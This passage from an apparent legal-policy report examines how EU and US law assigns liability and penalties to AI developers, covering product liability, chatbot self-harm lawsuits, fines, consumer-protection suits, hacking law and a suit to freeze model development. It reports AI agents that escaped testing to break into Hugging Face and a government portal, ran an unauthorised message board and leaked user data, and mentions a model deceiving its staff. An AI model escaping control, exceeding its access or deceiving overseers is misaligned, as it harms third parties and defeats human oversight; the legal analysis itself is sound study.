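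Another presumption, which seems written with AI in mind, applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link. The patient then need only show that the defect or link is likely. The European Parliament and Council add in the preamble that someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain the system's specific characteristics to establish that difficulty. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but will normally need to produce its evidence to do so.

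European judges had already moved in this direction. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 case in which the Court of Justice ruled that a pacemaker could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the particular device was faulty. In 2017 the court let judges in vaccine cases rely on serious, specific and consistent evidence even where scientists had reached no consensus. The pacemaker ruling could help patients because one successful case about an AI model's dosing errors would be strong evidence for anyone who had used the same version.

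These rules also bring patients closer to an answer than any transparency report does, because a patient can demand specific documents and a developer that refuses risks losing the case. But a company may prefer losing to handing over its files, and the documents may show what it knew without explaining why it thought the risk acceptable.

#### Which losses it covers

Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and for the destruction of data they don't use professionally. They can claim lost income if it results from one of these kinds of damage. They can claim for pain and suffering only as far as national law allows.

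Pure financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves. ActuIA gives the example of the bank JPMorgan Chase, which warned customers in October 2026 that they would bear any losses if they gave their login details to an AI agent. If an agent emptied a customer's account, the customer could not use the directive to recover the money from the agent's developer, even if the software was plainly defective.

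Hugging Face could not use the directive either, because it gives companies no claim for their own losses and excludes data they use for work, and because the model behind most of the attack was never released.

#### Defects nobody could have found

A developer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence is hard to establish, because a developer can't rely on its own ignorance when a known method would have revealed the defect. For example, the defence would probably fail for a model that misstates the dose of one brand of tablet if someone could have found the error by asking the model about each brand in turn.

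The relevant period includes the time after release when the developer can still update the model. A developer that learns of an error in March and doesn't correct it can't defend itself by pointing to what scientists knew in January. It also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect first appeared in a later update that it controlled.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

All 27 member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only three had done so. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Twelve more had drafts, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along.

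Germany's parliament was due to vote on its product liability reform on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed it that week, according to a press release (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

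The delay matters to injured people because a directive binds governments, so until Austria passes its law, an Austrian patient generally can't enforce the new rules directly against a private developer. Judges should still interpret existing Austrian law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The national laws will also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Finland's draft has no defence for defects nobody could have discovered, while Germany and at least eight other countries are keeping that defence. Denmark's draft lets courts order companies to create new documents by compiling information they already have. Finland's would limit courts to existing evidence and would not let them enforce disclosure with fines. A patient in Finland might therefore be compensated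 for an undiscoverable defect, but have more trouble seeing the developer's tests than a patient in Denmark would.

### The AI Liability Directive and the fight over reviving it

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people suing under national negligence rules. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The person suing would still have had to establish the fault. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, it could have helped businesses and victims of discrimination.

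The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, attributes the withdrawal to the Commission's campaign to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The Commission had also concluded that member states and Parliament were unlikely to agree on a text.

In October 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, the dispute returned to the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay for. She wants a new law that also covers testing and development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

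Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, some of which have yet to take effect. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has taken much the same view of autonomous agents. The split doesn't follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German member of Kokalari's political group, was among those who saw gaps in the law.

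Kokalari's argument is weak on compensation, because the AI Act lets authorities fine developers but doesn't give injured people a right to be compensated. A better argument for waiting is that the Product Liability Directive, which covers physical injuries, is about to take effect, and legislators could see how well it works before adding to it. But waiting won't help a business that an AI agent has attacked, or someone who has lost only money, because the directive excludes both. How existing law treats them is already clear enough to justify debating a new law.

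### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American courts have begun to face the same questions in lawsuits about chatbots and self-harm. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, aged fourteen, after months of conversation with characters on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google, in a federal court in Florida.

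In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the alleged failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Her ruling follows the distinction between a tool and the contents of a book, and it gives injured people a reason to base their cases on an app's safeguards instead of a chatbot's words.

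The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the claims. If a chatbot's replies were protected speech, courts could hold a developer liable for them only within narrow limits. Judge Conway wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech, though she accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also let the case go forward on the claim that Google had supplied a component of the product.

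The ruling was important but limited, because at that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether the law could provide a remedy. Judge Conway left the speech question open, and the parties never returned to it. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on terms they did not make public. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

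### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Sixteen-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI in a California state court that August, alleging negligence, defective design and failure to warn. They claimed the company had rushed the model to market and designed it to encourage emotional dependence.

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. In its reply that November, the company said that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. A jury could find some of these arguments about causation and misuse persuasive. The terms-of-use argument is the weakest, because a company that lets teenagers use its product should expect some of them to break the rules, especially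 when they are in distress.

When OpenAI filed that reply, no court had decided in *Raine* whether ChatGPT was a product or whether its output was protected speech. The *Garcia* ruling doesn't bind California's courts, because it came from a federal trial judge in Florida. Many similar suits have followed *Raine*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, which represents the Raines with another firm, had brought a dozen complaints against OpenAI by October 2026. California's courts have combined many of them into one coordinated proceeding. Tech Justice Law filed four more suits that month and expected them to join it.

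The newer suits also involve harms other than suicide. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that controlled her seizures, and that she died, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They argue that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence. A Florida man claims that bad medical advice from ChatGPT led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

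These cases resemble the pharmacy example, but there is no pharmacy in between to share the blame. Judge Conway's distinction is also harder to apply to them, because the alleged defect is in the advice itself. A lawyer could still describe the defect as a missing safeguard, since the app could have refused to plan anyone's withdrawal from a prescription drug. If courts always accept that description, the exclusion for ideas will cover very little. If they reject it, developers could, strangely, be liable for weak age checks but immune for fatal medical advice.

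### What the pharmacy's patient could recover

Suppose the patient's loss is 100,000 dollars or euros. Hospital treatment accounts for 50,000, pain and suffering for 20,000, and earnings lost during three months of recovery for 30,000. The patient is a freelance illustrator, and a small publisher waiting for the illustrations loses another 10,000.

As before, the developer knew its model's error rate, and the pharmacy dropped the pharmacist's check despite a clear warning. If a California jury finds both negligent and assigns 30 per cent of the fault to the developer and 70 per cent to the pharmacy, either one may have to pay all of the patient's financial losses, but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. In the EU, suppose the patient has persuaded a court that a defect in the model made the assistant defective software.

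| Loss | What the developer could owe in California, for negligence | What the developer could owe under the EU directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment, 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Lost earnings, 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Pain and suffering, 20,000 | 6,000; the pharmacy owes the other 14,000 | 20,000 where national law compensates it, otherwise nothing |
| The publisher's loss, 10,000 | Normally nothing | Nothing |
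| Total | 86,000 | 100,000 or 80,000 |

The patient can collect each sum only once, and a developer that pays more than its share can try to recover the difference from the pharmacy. Both systems allow the patient to claim the lost earnings because they result from a physical injury. If the patient had noticed the mistake in time to avoid injury but lost a week's work sorting out the prescription, neither system would normally make the developer pay for that week.

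The totals are similar, but the patient has to prove quite different things to get them. The California jury had to find that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is hard to prove when the developer gave a clear warning and relied on a pharmacist's check. If the jury had put all the fault on the pharmacy, the developer would have owed nothing for negligence. Under the directive, the developer's care doesn't matter, and the pharmacy's contribution doesn't reduce the developer's liability. The warning would also matter less because, according to the directive's preamble, warnings alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

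### Settling before anyone has to explain

Most claims like this never reach a verdict. Suppose the developer offers the patient 90,000 on condition that the terms stay secret and the developer admits no fault. The patient has good reasons to accept, since a trial could take years, cost more than the claim is worth and end in defeat.

A settlement would give the patient redress without a court ruling on the claim, so other patients would have no finding to rely on. It would also end the exchange of documents and spare executives from giving evidence under oath. Garcia's settlement likewise left unresolved whether a chatbot's output is speech, a question on which Character Technologies risked an unfavourable ruling in any appeal.

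Over many cases, this gives developers an advantage that the legal scholar Marc Galanter described in 1974. A company that expects to be sued repeatedly can settle the cases it would probably lose and fight the ones it would probably win, so the published rulings come to favour it. An individual who sues once has no reason to turn down a good offer to help the next person's case.

Settlements don't have to work this way, because the parties can agree on almost any terms. The patient could accept less money in return for the dosing tests, a written explanation of why the developer released the model, and permission to publish both. The developer might agree if its record was good. If it offered more money to avoid giving the explanation, the patient would have to choose between the explanation and the extra money.

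## When can public authorities or courts penalise a developer or make it stop?

If the patient accepts a secret settlement, the developer may still have to deal with the state, because the patient can give up only their own claim. A public authority might pursue the developer for breaking a reporting rule, such as the duty to publish a transparency report. It might accuse the developer of misleading the public, for example by advertising the model as reliable on prescriptions when the developer's own tests showed otherwise. Or it might try to penalise the developer for the injury itself, which is the hardest of the three, though it is the one most people would expect.

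### Fines for breaking a reporting rule

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident, breaks its own safety framework or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must also report these incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large ones. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue could therefore hide an incident without risking a fine under SB 53.

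New York and Illinois both allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, under the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate) and *Public Act 0538* (Illinois General Assembly). Before the amendment, New York's maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026.

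| Law | Maximum fine | Who can seek or impose it | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The attorney general, in court | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The attorney general, in court | January 2027 |
| Illinois | The same as New York | The attorney general, in court | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
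| EU, AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission | August 2026 |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer counts as "large" only if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so a single maximum fine in California would be less than a day's revenue. The European maximum for a company with €20 billion in yearly sales would be €600 million.

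The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations, and SB 53 has no rule for this. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing three models without risk tiers for any of four risks. OpenAI could owe at most $3 million in California if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each of the four risks counts separately for each release. In New York, the maximum for three violations would be $7 million under the current scale, compared with $70 million under the original one.

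New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement naming its owners and a contact for officials. The fine for operating without the statement is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A year of violations would therefore add up to $365,000 plus those fees, which is probably too little to make a large developer stop.

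Besides fining a developer, the Commission can order it to correct a problem, evaluate its models and restrict their access to the European market, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Losing that market could cost a company with many European customers far more than a fine of 3% of its turnover.

### Penalties for misleading the public

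A false claim about dosing accuracy falls under consumer protection law, not SB 53. Consumer protection law is much older and covers almost any business.

The main federal enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair or deceptive practices. By the end of September 2026, it had confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The executives can't just give a press statement and ignore follow-up questions, as OpenAI could when reporters asked about its missing risk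 tiers. However, FTC investigations are mostly confidential, so the people affected may never learn what the executives said.

Deception and unfairness are separate grounds for FTC action. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company made a misleading claim that mattered to consumers. A practice can be unfair even if the company promised nothing, as long as it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Johnson (2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*) reports that some experts want the FTC to treat break-ins by AI agents as deceptive or unfair. Unfairness seems the better fit, since Hugging Face could hardly have avoided the attack and didn't rely on any promise from OpenAI. The FTC would still have to show that an attack on a business injured consumers.

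Under its general powers, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence. It first obtains an order, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. An FTC case about AI agents would therefore probably begin with an order to change how the company tests them, which might do more good than a fine.

Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that these eight suits have the same lawyers and contain long identical passages.

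The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when it had no good basis for the claim. The harms they list include dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Their claims about rogue agents rely partly on what OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack. Iowa brings a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents.

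A claim of deception has a big practical advantage over a lawsuit for damages, because the state doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. State consumer laws also commonly allow a penalty for each violation. If a court found that OpenAI had misled 10,000 parents and imposed a $5,000 penalty for each, the total would be $50 million, far more than SB 53 allows for a single violation.

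OpenAI could argue that words such as "safe" and "trustworthy" are too vague to be false, and courts give companies some room to boast. That defence will be harder to make for specific statements. The attorneys general point to an unfulfilled pledge to spend a larger share of computing power on safety research, which a court can check against the company's records, and to the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app.

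In a deception case, the state penalises a developer for making a reassuring statement. Suppose two developers sell equally bad models to pharmacies, and only one advertises its model as reliable. Both models injure patients, but only the developer that advertised its model as reliable can be liable for deception. The other might have protected itself with a disclaimer that no patient read.

### Why criminal hacking law fits badly

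Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in the autumn that prosecutors would have had an easy case if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face's servers. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would make them read like an indictment containing "the defendant's own confession of guilt".

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal hacking law, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Johnson explains that Justice Department guidance requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face, and the company didn't connect them to the attack until nine days later. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the department's cybersecurity unit, told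 Johnson that he wouldn't look to the statute as it stands.

Kiran Raj, another former Justice Department official, says in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) that even if the agents themselves meant to break in, their intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". American courts normally convict a company because of what an employee did and intended on the job. An agent isn't an employee, so the law doesn't allow the substitution that makes Ohm's point so vivid.

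Prosecutors could try to add together what different employees knew, as a federal appeals court let a jury do in 1987 in a case against the Bank of New England. This would help show that OpenAI as a whole knew about both the sighting in May and the alert in June. But combining employees' knowledge can't establish an intention that none of them had. List's theory of companies as agents doesn't establish one either, because OpenAI never decided, through any procedure, to enter Hugging Face.

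#### The argument from recklessness

Other lawyers think carelessness about an obvious danger should be enough. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared such a company to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could.

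A person is reckless if they know about a serious risk and take it without a good reason. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test continue looks a lot like recklessness, since staff had just found the agents' unauthorised message board. But one of the statute's offences covers reckless damage only when the defendant intentionally got into the computer, and a developer who is reckless about whether an agent will escape hasn't necessarily done that.

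Courts have long made the keepers of wild animals pay for injuries the animals cause, even when the keeper was careful. That rule is about compensation, so the tiger analogy is a much stronger argument for making the developer pay Hugging Face than for a criminal conviction.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could claim not to have known that they might. After a second, third or fourth incident, he thinks the next one involves knowledge, not just recklessness. By that test, OpenAI was in a worse position in July than its description of the behaviour as "unprecedented" suggests, because Anthropic had already disclosed the Mythos incident in April.

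Still, a company can know that agents sometimes break out without knowing that this test will end in a break-in. The argument becomes more convincing as the number of tests goes up, because a company that runs enough poorly contained hacking tests may be practically certain that one of them will reach somebody else's servers, just as the pharmacy's developer could expect some wrong doses. It isn't clear that a criminal court would accept this as knowledge, since the company couldn't have said which test or whose servers.

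The government has shown little interest in pursuing criminal cases. The FBI had announced no investigation when Tucker's article appeared on 24 September. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create rogue models to commit crimes, which would leave out every company that has disclosed an incident so far. Attorney General Todd Blanche took a broader view, saying that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law.

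Bot Mutiny reports that a nonprofit instead used California's hacking law to sue OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI called the suit completely without merit. The state law has a similar problem, because it covers only people who knowingly access a computer.

Congress could change the federal statute. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who has opened an investigation into the hacks, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have put forward a bill. Bailey doubts that rewriting the hacking law would help, partly because such laws are supposed to treat all technologies alike. Congress would also have to decide what mental state, if any, prosecutors must prove for a new offence. Requiring intention would leave them no better off, while requiring no mental state could convict a company that had taken every precaution and was simply unlucky. Recklessness seems the sensible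 choice, since it would cover a company that ignored a warning but not one that had none.

### The European Commission and the research exemption

European officials can fine a developer without proving a crime, but they must show that the AI Act applied. In late August 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had sent more than 30 developers its first formal requests for information under the Act, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

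On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission wants to know more about the break-ins, including whether the agents hit any EU-based organisations. It hasn't found that either company broke the law.

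The companies' best defence is probably that the attacks happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Companies that place a general-purpose model on the European market must assess risks and report serious incidents. According to Huxiu's article, these provisions together leave a gap for unreleased models, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

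Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, agrees that the Act doesn't cover development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat a model that escapes from a test as having been put into service, in comments to Euronews quoted in Bot Mutiny. A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to that of a virus from a laboratory.

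The comparison explains why the law *should* apply, since Hugging Face was not any safer when the model attacking it was unfinished. But it is a weak interpretation of the existing text. The Act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the market, which means supplying it to others for distribution or use. An agent that breaks into a server affects someone in the market, but nobody has supplied it to anyone.

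The Commission has better arguments than the virus:

- **Real-world testing.** *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the exemption for development doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Agents that reach the live internet are certainly in the real world. But the Act has in mind planned trials with human participants, so an accidental escape fits the phrase awkwardly.
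- **Internal use.** Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that a model may fall under the Act even if the public never gets it. The Act's preamble excludes purely internal uses only when they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that helps build a company's commercial models might fail that test.
- **The released model.** GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. If European customers already had access to Sol by 11 July, it is hard to see how the exemption could still cover it.

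The last of these seems the most promising, because the Commission could say that OpenAI failed to assess the risks of a model it was already selling, without having to broaden any definition. It would also explain a disagreement about reporting. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about its incident. If another company's attack involved only an unreleased model, the duty to report might not apply.

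If the Commission loses this argument, developers will have an odd incentive. A developer could be fined hundreds of millions of euros if its agent attacked a company after release, but could not be fined under the AI Act for the same attack the day before release.

### A lawsuit to stop development

Every penalty described so far comes after something has gone wrong. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to act earlier, by stopping Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They aren't asking for damages or a fine.

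#### The legal basis

The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Despite its name, the law also applies outside disputes between competitors. A private party that wins can get an order to stop the practice and sometimes the return of money, but no damages. Only public prosecutors can seek penalties.

A plaintiff can use this law to enforce other laws by arguing that a company's breach of them is an unlawful business practice. The nonprofits say that the five companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's use of their property, such as computer systems. This closely resembles California's definition of a nuisance, such as factory smoke that makes the neighbours ill. Courts have long been able to order a factory to stop causing a nuisance before the full extent of the harm is known.

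The plaintiffs must also have lost money or property themselves. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count as a loss.

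The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* takes much of its evidence from the defendants. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's filing for a share offering, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The warning is well chosen, because courts prefer to award damages and generally stop an activity only when money would be an inadequate remedy. If no insurer could cover the harm, nobody might be able to pay for it afterwards.

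#### The objections

The companies didn't immediately comment on the suit. The most obvious of their likely arguments is that the order would be far too broad. It would ban new models that read X-rays or translate contracts along with ones that practise cyberattacks. A judge who accepted all the evidence about escaped agents could issue a much narrower order, such as a ban on testing hacking agents on any computer with a route to the internet.

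The companies can also argue that this is a decision for legislators. California judges sometimes decline cases under this law that would require them to run complex economic policy, and supervising five companies' research would surely qualify. The legislature has considered the dangers of frontier models and, in SB 53, chose to require disclosure. But publishing a framework under SB 53 doesn't authorise a company to develop whatever it likes. The statute's duties expressly add to those under other laws, so a company can comply with it and still be committing a nuisance.

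Human extinction is also harder to prove than the agents' break-ins, because it is a prediction and the break-ins have already happened. An executive's guess of 25% is weak evidence for it, even when the guess is against his own interest. The nonprofits reply that the companies can't describe the danger as enormous to the public and as speculative to a judge. That is a fair criticism of the companies' inconsistency, but a court would still need to know how likely the danger is.

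Finally, an order would bind only the defendants. Developers in China and elsewhere could continue, and some might be less careful. This is a good reason to prefer an international agreement. But it is a poor defence for a company that is breaking the law, just as a factory can't keep poisoning its neighbours on the grounds that a competitor abroad would make the same product.

The nonprofits will probably not get the freeze they ask for, but they might get further with a smaller request based on California's SB 53. New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws expressly bar private lawsuits. SB 53 does not, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, though it lets only the attorney general seek civil penalties. Someone who lost money because a developer broke SB 53 could therefore try to use California's Unfair Competition Law to make the developer comply. A court might refuse if it concluded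 that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general.

### What a fine does for the person harmed

A fine under these laws doesn't go to the person whose injury or loss led to the case. Illinois pays its penalties into a fund connected with the attorney general's office. If Hugging Face had been in Illinois and a developer had unlawfully concealed an attack on it, the state could collect $1 million while Hugging Face paid for its own repairs. The attorneys general suing OpenAI may be able to get customers' money back, because consumer laws often let a court order a company to return it, but this wouldn't help a bystander who never bought anything.

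The person harmed may still benefit in other ways. A fine can deter the company from doing the same thing again, though a fine of 3% of turnover is more likely to do so than one worth less than a day's revenue. An investigation can uncover documents that the victim couldn't afford to obtain by suing. Many people also want someone in authority to declare that what happened to them was wrong.

Whether a fine expresses condemnation depends on what it is for. In 1965 the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished punishments, which express a community's condemnation, from penalties such as parking tickets, which don't. A large fine for lying about a dangerous model could express condemnation, but only of the lie.

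If a developer loses control of a model and someone dies, it owes no reporting penalty in California as long as it reports the death on time. A developer that conceals a critical safety incident may owe $1 million, even if the incident was a model deceiving its staff and nobody was hurt. Regulators depend on honest reports, so the law has reason to punish concealment, but the dead person's family would be right to feel that neither outcome had anything to do with them. A fine for late reporting in New York would also leave open who was responsible for the harm, because the law there preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was.

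Sometimes the misreporting contributes to the harm. If the developer had told the pharmacy that its model got one dose in a million wrong, when its tests had found one in ten thousand, that figure might have led the pharmacy to drop the pharmacist's check. A penalty for the false figure would then punish conduct that helped put the patient in hospital. The same is true if a developer's published framework promised a safeguard that would have prevented an attack, but the developer never installed it. In such cases the victim would at least have a public finding to take to a civil court, where the developer would find it harder to claim that it had been careful.

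## Who is left without recourse, and which reforms would help?

Many of the people AI systems affect can't get a claim against the developer heard, and a public finding against the developer does little for them. The table lists the recourse against developers that American or European law offers five groups, with "none" where nothing dependable exists.

| Affected people | Attributability | Answerability | Liability to sanction |
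| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paying user | A court's finding of fault or defect, unless the contract requires arbitration | None, short of a lawsuit | Redress for injury; penalties for misleading claims |
| Person assessed by a deployer's system, such as a job applicant | A finding in a discrimination case, usually about the deployer | None from the developer; some deployers must give reasons | Discrimination law, mostly against the deployer |
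| Bystander | A court's finding, if the victim knows whose model it was | None, short of a lawsuit | Redress for injury or damaged property; usually none for lost money alone |
| People sharing a diffuse harm | A finding in a class action or a state's lawsuit | None | Penalties and refunds under consumer law; for people who aren't customers, usually none |
| People abroad | A finding by a court at home, which may be hard to enforce | None; the EU's AI Office can ask questions, but reports to no victim | Redress under the EU directive; elsewhere, usually none |

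People have the least recourse when they want answers from an AI developer. An American lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons even if a model made the assessment, but this rule doesn't apply to the company that trained the model. Discrimination law may cover some developers. In 2024 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, sue Workday, whose software screens candidates, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. A company that supplied a general-purpose model for such software would be harder to hold liable.

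Legislators left some of the gaps in the last column on purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills moved away from liability and towards transparency after the fight over California's SB 1047. The San Francisco Public Press reports that late amendments in California and New York removed liability provisions and financial remedies that the sponsors had originally proposed.

### Harms that never become a lawsuit

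People can't complain about a harm they never discover. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI has admitted that its agents leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images and broke into a nonpublic Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Australian patients can't detect an intruder on a government server, so they would have to hear about it from the government or OpenAI.

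Time limits on lawsuits can make this worse if they start when the harm happens. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill for state legislatures that would give victims of catastrophic harm six years to sue from the day they discover the injury. That would help people who find out late, but someone still has to tell them they were harmed.

Other victims know about their loss but can't afford to pursue it. Suppose a faulty shopping assistant overcharges five million customers by $20 each. Together they have lost $100 million, but no customer would hire a lawyer to recover $20. A class action can combine the claims, or a state attorney general can sue. Both work fairly well for recovering money but badly for harms without a price, such as the loss to people who used the German wiki before OpenAI's agents filled it with messages.

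Laws aimed at catastrophes mostly don't address diffuse harms. Gizmodo reported that Public Citizen, a consumer group, criticised the Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026, for doing nothing about algorithmic discrimination, consumer fraud or harm to young people's mental health. But the draft improved on state law in one respect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's definition of catastrophic risk didn't require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. That would remove one obstacle to counting a hundred separate overdoses as a catastrophe.

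### What users sign away

OpenAI's terms for American consumers, effective December 2024, required private arbitration for most disputes and barred class actions. They also limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or the past year's fees. Users could opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, though probably few did.

These terms bind only people who accept them. If the pharmacy's patient faints at the wheel and hits a cyclist, the cyclist has agreed to nothing and can go straight to court. A paying user with the same injuries might have to go to arbitration first. Courts often refuse to enforce terms that excuse gross carelessness or deliberate wrongdoing. The EU's Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from limiting their liability by contract, so these terms are mostly an American problem.

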